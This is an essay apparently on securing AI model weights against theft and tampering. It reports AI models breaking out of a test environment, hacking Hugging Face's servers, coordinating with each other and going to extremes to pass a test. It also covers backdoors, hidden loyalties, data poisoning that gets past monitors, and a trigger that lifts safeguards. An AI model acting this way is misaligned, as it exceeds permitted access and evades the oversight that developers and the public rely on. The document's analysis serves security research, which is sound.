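| Its secrets stay at level two | No public rating exists, but outside researchers reached OpenAI's internal systems in under 72 hours |
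| China begins merging its AI companies in mid-2026, and its leading project's weights reach level three | In September, US agencies still named six separate Chinese developers, and companies such as Moonshot AI publish their weights |
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind | The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are roughly three to seven months behind |
| AI can do half of the hacking tasks that would take an expert team of five people five hours | Two OpenAI models broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run |
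| China hasn't yet stolen a leading model's weights | No theft is publicly known |

The forecast for American weights looks close to correct, but the companies might score lower on Dean's own scale. Dean thought the threat from insiders was keeping OpenAI and Anthropic at level two at the end of 2024, and Anthropic's protections still don't cover sophisticated insiders.

The forecast was most clearly wrong about China. Dean expected Chinese companies to start guarding their weights once the government took over, but companies that release their weights publicly have no reason to guard them. Hacking ability has advanced at least as fast as Dean forecast, although it was tested on a simulated network that nobody was defending.

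Outsiders also take the wider scenario more seriously now. In 2025, the forecasting company FutureSearch studied the group's models and concluded that AI able to outperform the best human programmers would arrive later than the group forecast. A year later, it thought many of the scenario's specific predictions were "scarily close" to reality. But accuracy about the pace of AI progress is little evidence that the scenario is right about how a government or company would respond to a theft. Those responses remain untested because the scenario sets the theft in February 2027.

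### Theft in simulation games

In role-playing games, people have to react to events. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. In the usual version, two teams play the US and Chinese governments and two play technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn represents about two years. Every turn, each team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to divide its research effort, and it can keep either choice secret.

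Teams advance along a fixed tree of AI technologies towards AI that would transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did. They also have scores for military, cyber and diplomatic power. A facilitator decides what happens when their plans conflict, often using dice. If a team deploys the most advanced AI, a dice roll determines whether it is safe, with better odds for teams that have done more safety research.

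Theft of weights or secrets was among the most common events in the games. Governments stole more often than companies did. They used hacking as well as traditional methods such as bribery. Many players neglected security early on and discovered near the end that a rival had stolen what they had spent the game building.

Late thefts changed the course of a game the most. Surprisingly often, the side that was behind in research was better at hacking and could steal what the other had built. Thefts sometimes succeeded even after a company and its government had combined their defences. A theft in the final turn could lead to an attack, hurried negotiations, or both sides deploying their AI at once. In several games the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from deploying, whether or not there had been a theft.

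In almost every game, facilitators offered teams the choice to delay deploying the most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, and no team took it, although some players paused earlier in development, often with good results. This complicates the argument that theft removes time for caution. If leaders always deploy in the end, a theft can only prevent safety work they would have done before deploying.

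Theft was common partly because of the rules. Hacking power is one of a team's main scores, stealing is an obvious way to use it, and the technology tree makes catching up valuable. Most players, including those who played China, came from Europe or North America, and many already worked on AI or were training to. Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not compare games with and without a major theft, which would be the most useful test here.

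The records are also thin. The findings are the recollections of three facilitators who designed the game, ran it and co-wrote the paper. They filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these problems and would like other teams to run games. AI 2027 also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, so the theft in its scenario may partly reflect the same habit among players and shouldn't count as wholly separate evidence.

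### What each method can establish

Formal models are the strongest of these methods only for checking whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions. They show that a shorter lead can make a rational leader act less safely, but that it doesn't have to if rivals can watch each other and respond. Whether either result applies to theft depends on which assumptions fit today's developers, and mathematics can't settle that.

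Forecasts rank next because events can prove them wrong. Dean's forecast is already a useful record of how well people in 2025 could predict security levels. If a theft becomes public, the response predicted in the scenario can also be compared with the real one.

Of the three methods, simulation games give the weakest evidence about how likely an outcome is. They are better for finding moves that a model's designer might leave out, such as a hacking power waiting until the last moment to steal a research power's work. A designer could then add that move to a model, or a government could prepare for it, without assuming that it is as common in reality as in the games.

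## How weak security removes oversight

The theft of a model's weights can raise risk even if the thief attacks nobody and no rival develops AI faster as a result. A developer that holds every copy of a model can observe it, correct it and stop it. The developer can do none of these things to a stolen copy, and may not even know it exists.

### What only a sole holder can do

| While the developer holds every copy, it can | After a theft |
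|---|---|
| Monitor how people use the model | The thief's use never appears in the developer's logs |
| Fix faults | The thief's copy keeps them |
| Withdraw the model | The thief's copy keeps running |
| Cut off a user | The thief decides who uses the copy |
| Carry out a regulator's orders | The orders don't affect the copy unless the regulator can find the thief and has power over them |

Developers and governments used several of these powers in 2026. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated the research model mainly responsible, encrypted it and blocked researchers' access to it. In June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest leading models. Such an order can work because customers reach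 the models through Anthropic's servers, but it would not affect a foreign intelligence agency that had its own copy.

A stolen model may still be supervised to some extent. A state agency would presumably monitor its copy, if only to protect its own secrets, and might be stricter than a commercial developer about connecting it to the internet. But the agency would answer to nobody outside its government and would know less about the model than the people who trained it. As with misuse, theft adds to the problem mainly when no open-weight model has the same capabilities, because open-weight models already run without any overseer.

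### Faults that nobody has found yet

A thief who means no harm can still lose control of a stolen model, because developers often learn about a model's faults long after they finish training it. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems during a test. Anthropic's first search for such incidents, in July, missed the set of transcripts that contained this one, and it found the incident only in August. Someone who stole the model in January would have had it for seven months before Anthropic learned of the incident, and would not have had the transcripts that recorded it.

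OpenAI's research model is a more serious example. OpenAI trained it in May and June and discovered the intrusion in July. Suppose a spy had copied the weights in late June for a company that wanted help with ordinary programming. The copy would still have worked after OpenAI withdrew the model in July. The company would also have lacked the standing instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that these could reduce a model's tendency to break into computer systems more than a hundredfold in a test OpenAI built after the incident. The company might have learned of the danger when OpenAI published its findings in August, but only if it knew which model it had.

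Most other safety measures depend on security because they protect only the copies of a model that the developer controls. Developers use tests to decide when to hold a model back, filters to block dangerous requests, and monitoring to catch bad behaviour. Good behaviour that a model learns in training, however, is copied with the weights, and a thief who only wants a useful assistant has little reason to train it away. Better training could therefore reduce the risk of an accident after a theft, but would do little against a thief who wanted to cause harm.

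### Holding a model back

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, hoping to give the software industry time to prepare for the model's hacking ability. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

A leak of the model's weights would shorten the time partners have to fix flaws before attackers get a similarly capable model. If open-weight models trail by six months in hacking ability and the weights leak after one month, the partners keep the repairs they have made, but attackers can start looking for the remaining flaws five months early. If Anthropic knew about the leak, it could at least warn the partners and give more organisations access.

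The April breach through contractors showed that restricting access was hard even when nobody stole the weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on how companies should protect their internal models, reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day its restricted release began.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new leading model to help build its successors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The wait is meant to stop AI from improving itself faster than people can control it. That month, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days, which it calls an experiment.

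Critics think these periods are too short even if no weights leak. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress to estimate how much a wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A 60-day wait would delay it by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are modest because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says the offer of 14 days nearly left him speechless.

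A leak during the wait would let the thief do exactly what the developer has agreed not to do:

days when only the thief uses the model for AI research = length of the wait − day of the theft

If someone steals the model on day 10 of a 60-day wait, the thief can use it for research during the remaining 50 days. If the thief has an eleventh of the developer's computing power, and research speed is proportional to computing power, those 50 days would produce about as much as four and a half days of the developer's own research. But for a rival that is months behind, the stolen model would be much better than any it had, so the theft might speed up the rival more than the wait slowed the developer. The developer could still use the wait to study its own copy, although discovering the theft would give it a reason to end the wait early.

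Delaying the training itself is much less vulnerable to theft, because an untrained model has no weights to steal, though intruders could still steal the plans for it. Anthropic moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage of Amodei's essay in which he says the purpose was mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. The Straits Times reports that the delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many were serious.

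Anthropic also held back models it had already trained. It paused general releases until it could improve its filters against misuse, and it limited its staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). These delays protect the public only while the weights stay secret, so a developer that plans to rely on them should secure its systems before it trains the model.

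### The July 2026 incident

A developer can also lose oversight of a model that nobody has stolen, if the model can reach too much of the developer's infrastructure. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models that it had meant to keep off the internet. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to a research model that was comparable in size to GPT-5.6 Sol and never intended for release. Its fuller account shows that models had found ways onto the internet well before the intrusion at Hugging Face.

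| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees a model leaving messages for other models and using the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI investigates an outage that the models caused, makes repairs and later resumes the tests |
| 11 July | The models get into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing which model was responsible |
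| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the models' activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and login details. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and data. The attacking models also used a few accounts at other online services and gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its products and customer data were not affected.

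Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, using an AI monitoring system that separates real alarms from routine noise. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own models nine days after it happened and four days after Hugging Face made it public. The delay since late May is more troubling, because OpenAI already had evidence that its models were getting around restrictions. The people who handled the July outage did not know how significant it was. These delays happened even though the models were running on OpenAI's own computers, with the company's staff and records at hand. A thief who knew less about the model might have taken longer to realise what it was doing.

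Afterwards, OpenAI separated risky research from the internet and from other internal systems, and tightened access to model weights. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now monitors the model's written reasoning throughout training and tests that involve tools. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also delayed major training runs, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

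### From a test incident to a catastrophe

In September, Amodei argued that a similarly misaligned but more capable group of models could have caused catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He acknowledged that the incident is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small.

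His argument assumes that models will become better at hacking, that later ones will still be willing to do what these did, and that defences won't improve quickly enough. The first assumption is well supported, since two newer OpenAI models have already beaten the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. The other two are less certain, because OpenAI is training its models to stop when a task seems impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions, and its monitoring is much better than it was in July.

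One objection is that the July incident is evidence about an unusual test rather than about the models people normally use, because the July models ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking requests and had left out the filters that protect its public service, so that it could measure everything the models could do. It was also not monitoring their reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its later monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

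The objection is right about ordinary customers, but it is weaker inside a developer or after a theft. Developers have to test models without safeguards to learn what they can do, so the same conditions will recur with more capable models. A thief who takes only the weights will also run the model without the external safeguards. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough at scale. If a model broke out in one of every hundred hacking tests without safeguards, the reduction would leave one in ten thousand, or a hundred break-outs in a million tests. The estimate of the monitoring's effect may also be optimistic, because OpenAI already knew what the models had done when it improved its monitors.

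The tests were also unusually likely to provoke this behaviour. The models' task was to exploit software, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems. Of the problems the models discussed with each other during the incident, 93 percent were among those 198. OpenAI found that the models would go to extremes to pass the test. Some copies refused to take part because they recognised that the others were attacking real systems. The incident is weaker evidence of danger than one in which models sought lasting power would be. But the narrow goal of passing a test was enough to cause a serious intrusion, and the copies that refused did not prevent it.

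Hugging Face described the intrusion five days before OpenAI's first statement, without yet knowing whose models were responsible, so the evidence that it happened does not depend on OpenAI. Some people doubt OpenAI's motives for publicising the incident, and the company does have an interest in making its models look powerful. The security expert Marcus Hutchins called the statement "a PR announcement first", according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*.

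Other incidents suggest that models often escape restrictions but rarely do as much damage. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more cases, at all the major AI companies, of AI agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions. Anthropic's incidents required less skill. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, during exercises that told them to break into a fictional target. The models may have treated real systems as part of the exercise, which would make the incidents better evidence of careless testing than of dangerous aims.

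The July incident therefore makes it much more credible that a model could escape its developer's systems and go unnoticed for days. But it provides little support for Amodei's timetable of 6 to 12 months, which also depends on how quickly developers and everyone else improve their defences.

### Security against outsiders and insiders

The models in the July incident were already inside, so login checks, guarded buildings and background checks, which control who can get in, would not have prevented it. To limit the damage an insider can do, a developer has to give each person and model only the access they need, separate its systems from each other, require a second person's approval for dangerous actions, and keep records that someone reviews. A company could defend well against foreign hackers and still lose control of a model it had connected to too many of its own systems.

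Some internal models need more protection than the public ones. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists versions without trained refusals, which companies use for safety tests, and models that researchers have trained to misbehave in order to study them. Other internal models have access to the systems that train and run models. The essay recommends that companies keep an inventory of these models, assess each one's abilities, safeguards and access, and protect the riskier ones well enough to stop most state-backed attacks. OpenAI's safety policy already requires extra security for models at its highest level of capability, even if it never releases them. According to the essay, this policy could miss a less capable model without safeguards, or one that nobody has tested.

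More oversight can also mean giving more people inside access. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. These evaluators can check whether the company keeps its safety promises, but a spy could target them or their accounts, so they need the same limits as employees.

A developer can test a model thousands of times before giving it any access, record everything it does and often read its reasoning, which no employer can do with its staff. But the threat of dismissal or prison may not deter a model from misbehaving, and many copies can work at once. The copies are also much less independent than the fifty employees in Nevo's calculation of the chance of a leak. A fault in one copy is probably present in all of them, and copies can influence each other. In July, at least one copy that had doubted whether it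 should attack Hugging Face went ahead after another copy told it to.

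## How tampering could corrupt a model

If someone secretly tampers with a model, its developer still holds every copy and could correct or stop the model at any time, but doesn't know there is a reason to.

### What an intruder could change

| Target | What tampering could do | Who might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Teach the model behaviour that its developer did not intend | People who publish text that the developer collects; data suppliers; insiders |
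| Training code | Slow training down, spoil the result or change what the model learns | Insiders, intruders, and people who maintain software that the developer uses |
| Stored weights | Replace the finished model with a different one | Insiders and intruders with access to the servers |
| Safety tests and monitors | Hide a fault that the model already has | Insiders and intruders with access to the tests |

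*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering, describes training data as the main target. Developers collect most of the text for the first and longest stage of training from the public internet, so an outsider can try to influence it by publishing text online, without breaking in. But the outsider can't control whether the developer collects that text, filters it out or removes its effect in later training. The data for later stages is mostly private, so an attacker usually needs inside access to tamper with it, and that access would also reveal how the developer's filters work.

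Crude edits to the weights are easier to detect than subtle ones. Developers save copies of a model throughout training and record its error rate, which would jump if somebody scrambled the weights. In an essay, Banerjee suspects that some developers are moving too fast to check for tampering. It would be more serious if an attacker replaced the whole model with one trained elsewhere, because the developer's clean training data would then offer no protection.

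Some attackers would only want to make a rival's technology worse. The Stuxnet program, which many experts attribute to the US and Israel, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings, and the CIA's Operation Merlin passed flawed nuclear weapon designs to Iran. A worse AI model would waste its developer's time and money, but it probably wouldn't cause a catastrophe. A model that works well but sometimes acts on someone else's behalf is more dangerous.

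### Hidden triggers and hidden loyalties

A model with a *hidden trigger*, which researchers usually call a backdoor, behaves normally until a particular cue appears. The cue might be a phrase, a name or a sign that the model is working for a certain customer. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model in 2028 that writes subtly flawed software only when it seems to be working on American code. In their scenario, banks, defence contractors and government agencies install the software, and Chinese spies use the flaws to get into their systems.

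Banerjee is unsure that such a trigger would go unnoticed. A cue that appears in all American code would probably also appear in the developer's tests. An obscure cue is easier to hide, but it affects only the few places where it occurs. This trade-off matters less to attackers who can supply the cue themselves. Someone who knew a phrase that switched off a model's refusals would have much of what a thief wants, without needing chips to run the model. The developer would still have logs of the conversations, though.

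A model with a *hidden loyalty* covertly pursues the aims of a particular person or organisation while appearing to work normally for its operator. It judges for itself when it can help, so it needs no fixed cue. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes a scenario in which loyal models take over AI research, tamper with their successors' training to pass on the loyalty, and eventually seize power for whoever they secretly serve. That could be a foreign state or the head of the AI company. Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can often override security controls and give a business reason for unusual access.

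Banerjee thinks hidden loyalties are very concerning if developers can reliably train a particular disposition into a model and it is hard to prove that the disposition is there. These conditions partly conflict, because if nobody can easily tell whether a model has a hidden loyalty, the attacker can't be sure the training worked either, though it at least knows which loyalty to look for.

### Whether sabotage is enough for a catastrophe

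The essay that calls sabotage sufficient for catastrophe imagines a developer whose weights are safe even from the most capable states, and argues that an attacker could still cause a disaster with the model. The argument needs four premises:

1. A developer can restrict what leaves its network more easily than what enters it.
2. An attacker can use what enters to corrupt the model or the system that monitors it.
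3. The developer trusts the corrupted model and puts it to work.
4. Some capable attacker wants this to happen.

A developer can cap outgoing traffic and still get its work done because most research results are small, but it can't limit incoming data as tightly because training requires enormous amounts of it. Poisoned data can also be far smaller than stolen weights. In one large experiment, the poisoned documents that were enough to plant a trigger contained about 420,000 tokens, or roughly 1.7 megabytes of text. A two-terabyte model is about a million times larger, and still more than ten thousand times larger if a thief compresses it a hundredfold. But the developer can store incoming data and inspect it for months before using it.

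For the second premise, the essay considers two cases. If the model would already act against its developer given the chance, the attacker only has to weaken the monitor that holds it back. If the model is well behaved, its developer will probably watch it less closely, and the attacker has to make it misbehave. The essay predicts that this would be much easier than stealing the weights, partly because users can easily talk models out of their refusals. That comparison is weak because a user who gets around a refusal affects one conversation, whereas a tamperer needs a change that lasts through the rest of training and through testing. Apparent good behavior also doesn't always lead developers to watch a model less closely. Since the July 2026 incident, OpenAI has monitored the reasoning of its most capable models during training and tool-using tests, regardless of how they behave.

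Tampering could be worse than theft. A thief has to find chips and users for a stolen model, but a corrupted model runs in its developer's own data centres, with the developer's reputation behind it, and may help to build the next model. The Cipher Brief warns that China could tamper with models intended for American infrastructure or defence, a risk that grows as AI companies take on military work.

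The fourth premise is the most doubtful. According to the essay itself, attackers will probably be less interested in sabotage than in theft, and a government that made a rival's model uncontrollable would suffer the consequences too. Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely to tamper with models, but most of the aims they describe, such as making an enemy drone ignore certain targets, require the attacker to stay in control. A state that wanted to deter or delay a rival would only need to make the rival's model worse. Terrorists might accept an uncontrolled outcome, but Banerjee and Aarne expect them to manage only crude attacks, and don't expect criminal gangs to tamper with models because theft and ransomware pay better.

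A misaligned model is a more plausible candidate, since it might try to pass its aims on to its successor and could already be inside the developer's network. In June 2026, Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models probably lacked the ability to do this. The following month, OpenAI's models gained full control of one of the company's research clusters, so access is less of an obstacle than it seemed. However, those models were trying to pass a test, not to shape a successor.

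An attacker could also cause an uncontrolled outcome by mistake. Earlier research cited in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave much more broadly. A spy agency that only wanted a model to write flawed software might therefore make it hostile in other ways too. But testers can notice broad misbehaviour more easily, so the mistake might also ruin the operation.

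The argument is more convincing if the attacker wants a loyal model rather than an uncontrolled one, because a state or an ambitious executive could gain a great deal from a model that secretly served them. But Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* suggests that such attacks could be catastrophic only with AI much more capable than today's. So far, researchers have planted only much simpler behaviors in models.

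### What the poisoning experiments found

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the largest data-poisoning experiment up to that time. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's ordinary training text. The documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a certain cue. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to do this, but 100 were not.

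The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-weight model's training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the data. One earlier experiment set that share at 0.1 percent, which for this model would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. If the number of documents needed stays about constant as models grow, larger models are no harder to poison, and their developers have far more text to check.

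The pattern also held when Souly and colleagues further trained finished models to comply with harmful requests after a cue. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. But they did not test whether a trigger planted in the first stage survives the later training that turns a raw model into a product. In a related test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a trigger that made the model switch from English to German. Anthropic researchers had earlier found, in work on what they called sleeper agents, that triggers can survive standard safety training, but they had not planted those triggers in the first stage.

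Clean data can even strengthen a trigger, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They took a model that always answered in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. When they trained a copy of the original model, Qwen3-8B, on these lists alone, it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, it answered Michael in German 72 percent of the time and everyone else in English.

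The likely reason is that in the poisoned lists the task and the name always occur together, so training can't separate them and mostly links the German to the task. The clean lists contain the same task without the German, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model. If the clean examples match the poisoned ones closely, the share of the behaviour that the name brings out is

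share = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + k))

where p is the number of poisoned examples and k the number of clean ones. The constant a is small because the task is prominent in every example, and c is large because a name is a minor detail. With the paper's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, the share is about 3 percent with no clean data and 76 percent with 100,000 clean examples. The formula reproduces the shape of the results, though the researchers chose the constants for illustration and don't treat it as a proven explanation.

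The effect was smaller for harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of test-gaming, each paired with an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. Under that instruction, 6.7 percent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3 percent before training. Mixing in clean examples raised that share to as much as 15.7 percent, while answers under an ordinary instruction hardly changed. A developer that buys data from several suppliers and tests each batch separately could therefore find nothing wrong and still end up with a model that has a trigger. The language experiments used only two small open-weight models, with roughly 4 and 8 billion weights, and did not cover the first stage of training.

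Balcells Obeso and colleagues tested filters meant to catch training data that would make a model misaligned. Anthropic asked Claude to write examples that would misalign a small research model but get past a monitor much like the company's own. Claude succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by using fiction and role-play to disguise the behaviour. The test deliberately favoured Claude by letting it practise against the monitor, which an outside attacker couldn't normally do unless someone had stolen the monitor first. The monitor is also only one of Anthropic's defences. Voss (2026) reports in *Claude Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time* that Anthropic reproduced the misalignment in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, so the effect is not confined to small models.

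### What this implies for leading models

Researchers have used a small amount of data to plant a simple trigger in a small model, and have found that harmful training data can pass a realistic filter. They have not shown that an outsider could plant a complicated behaviour in a leading model that would survive everything the developer does before release.

Banerjee and Aarne extrapolate from the 250 documents to a model with 5 trillion weights, nearly 400 times as many as the largest in the experiment. They calculate that even if a filter caught 99.9 percent of the poison, the attack would work if poison made up only 0.00029 percent of the training data. They take this as evidence that filters have to be extraordinarily accurate. But the same filter would raise the number of documents the attacker needs from 250 to 250,000, and an operation of that size would be harder to keep secret. They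 also assume that the experimental result holds at a scale that no published experiment has tested.

The evidence from models in public use is mixed, but one case shows that public text can create a working trigger in a major product. Banerjee describes how xAI's Grok 4 learned to drop its safeguards when a user typed a cue associated with Pliny the Liberator, a security researcher who posts ways around AI safeguards online. These posts were apparently so common in the training data that the model learned the association by accident. Banerjee and Aarne report that Pliny deliberately planted a trigger in DeepSeek's R1 model through public code, but Banerjee had written in his own essay that he knew of no evidence that Pliny was secretly poisoning public code.

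Attempts to give models a political bias seem to have achieved less. Russia's Pravda network, about 150 websites, has published millions of articles apparently aimed at AI systems. In one preliminary study that Banerjee cites, only 5 percent of chatbot answers repeated disinformation. The researchers thought this happened mostly because the chatbots used poor sources when no good ones covered a topic.

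### Why detection is hard

A programmer can find a flaw hidden in the code of ordinary software, but poisoned training data makes slight changes across billions of a model's weights, which nobody can read as instructions. Testers mostly have to question the model and watch what it does, so they will miss behavior that depends on a hidden trigger unless they happen to supply that trigger.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, to favour a particular politician by encouraging users with extreme views to act on them. The models did so in about 70 percent of the relevant conversations and almost never when the views would have helped a different politician. They then tried five ways of uncovering the loyalty by questioning the models. None worked for testers who didn't know which politician to ask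 about, even if they knew which kind of conversation triggered the behaviour. When testers knew the politician, the highest success rate was 17 percent.

These models fall far short of a loyal AI that seizes power. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* notes that subtly favouring someone is quite different from planning strategically on their behalf. The loyalty was also so narrow that it sometimes failed to appear even when testers knew everything about it. A more ambitious loyalty would have to influence more of the model's behaviour, which might give testers more chances to notice it, unless the model could recognise a test.

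Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate random samples of 100 conversations for signs of trouble. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven highest-rated conversations were poisoned. When about 3 percent was poisoned, one of the three highest-rated was. But a developer can't rely on small samples if poison is as rare as in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. If all the documents were of similar length, a sample of 100 would have about a 1 in 6,000 chance of including any of the 250 poisoned ones. The developer would have to screen all the data, and even then a reader would see nothing suspicious in the number lists that taught a model German.

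Examining a model's internal activity may be more promising. In one study that Lamerton and Roger cite, simple measurements of this activity detected sleeper agents, although it is unclear whether the measurements would work on a model trained to avoid detection. Microsoft has also published research towards a scanner that would check open-weight models for hidden triggers.

### Records, reruns and independent checks

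Nobody can reliably recognise a corrupted model by inspecting it, so much of the defence consists of controlling how the model is made. The simplest measure protects the finished weights using a *hash*, a short code calculated from a file that changes if anything in the file changes. If two people must approve each release and the developer keeps comparing the running model's hash with the approved one, the developer will notice if someone swaps the model. The comparison won't detect corruption that happened before the approval.

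*Provenance records* cover the earlier stages. They show where each piece of training data came from, when the developer obtained it, which model, if any, wrote it, and who has changed it since. In the German experiment, such a record would have been the only visible clue. A developer can't identify poisoned data from these records alone, but after finding a fault, they can use the records to trace its source and find other models trained on the same data.

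If training were exactly reproducible, an independent team could repeat it from the recorded data and code and check that it produced the same weights. A mismatch would reveal a secret step, such as training on unrecorded data. At present, two runs of the same training generally give slightly different results, so a mismatch proves little. Saving a copy of the weights at every step, so that each step could be checked, is also impractical. For a two-terabyte model trained for 100,000 steps, the weights alone would take up 200,000 terabytes. Even exact reproduction would miss poisoned data that was already in the record, because the repeated run would produce the same corrupted weights.

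Banerjee proposes checking for a hidden trigger by running the entire dataset through the finished model and watching for bad behaviour. If the trigger is somewhere in the data, the model should react to it. The check requires a copy of the data that nobody could have altered, a lot of computing power and some idea of what bad behaviour looks like. It could still miss triggers that a model infers from harmless-looking examples, which researchers have also shown to be possible.

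Independent checks matter more as developers use AI to check other AI. If one corrupted model writes training data, grades safety tests and monitors its successor, a single act of tampering could compromise all three. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* therefore recommends that governments buy models from several companies and get their testing tools from a different source than the models they test. It also recommends that developers limit access to training systems, even for executives. Banerjee and Aarne propose that the US government organise exercises in which security companies try to poison leading models. These exercises would provide direct evidence to replace some of the extrapolation from small models.

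### Tampering compared with theft

Theft seems more likely than tampering for now, at least among capable attackers. A stolen copy of a leading model is useful to almost any state and can be used immediately. An attacker who tampers with a model has to wait for the developer to finish and release it, and may never learn whether the change survived. But poisoning public data requires no break-in, so many more people can attempt it. Tampering could also become more likely relative to theft if better security made theft harder, or if armies and governments came to depend on models that their enemies wanted to sabotage.

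Tampering is harder to notice than theft while it is happening, because a thief has to move a very large file out of the developer's systems, while tampering may involve only a few documents among hundreds of millions. Tampering is easier to investigate later. A stolen copy is out of the developer's reach, but the developer still has the corrupted model and its training data and can keep examining them as detection methods improve. This helps only if the developer keeps the data and has some reason to look again.

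A developer that discovers tampering can withdraw the model, return to a clean saved version and retrain, whereas nobody can retrieve stolen weights. How much this repairs depends on what the model did before it was withdrawn. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, the company finds the trigger after nine months, by which time the model has written nearly all new American software, and nobody can tell which parts are safe. If a tampered model had helped to train its successors, the developer would have to discard them too, unless it could show that they had not inherited the fault.

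## What strong security costs, and whether it is achievable

To prevent theft and tampering, a developer would have to keep out the most capable states, which no leading developer can reliably do today. Experts disagree about whether any company could. Trying would slow research, and a company that tried alone might fall behind its rivals.

### The dispute over feasibility

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It thought that off-the-shelf products and ordinary industry practice could not protect any internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. It left out measures that would need novel research, but engineers would still have to develop some of the measures it recommended, such as a tamper-resistant device that could run a model without ever releasing its weights.

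The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration or company culture. Some thought limiting the rate of outgoing data was extremely useful and barely affected legitimate work, while others thought it was ineffective and would severely harm that work. The experts agreed more about which measures belonged at each security level than about which ones mattered most, so a company that can adopt only some of them has little guidance on where to start. Nearly all the experts supported confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for use with large commercial models.

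Sceptics doubt that a company could protect model weights it uses every day from a state's top-priority operation for even two years. They also expect companies to reject the strictest measures, such as complete isolation, and adopt weaker ones under the same name. Better engineering could address the first doubt, but the second depends on whether companies are willing to accept the strictest measures.

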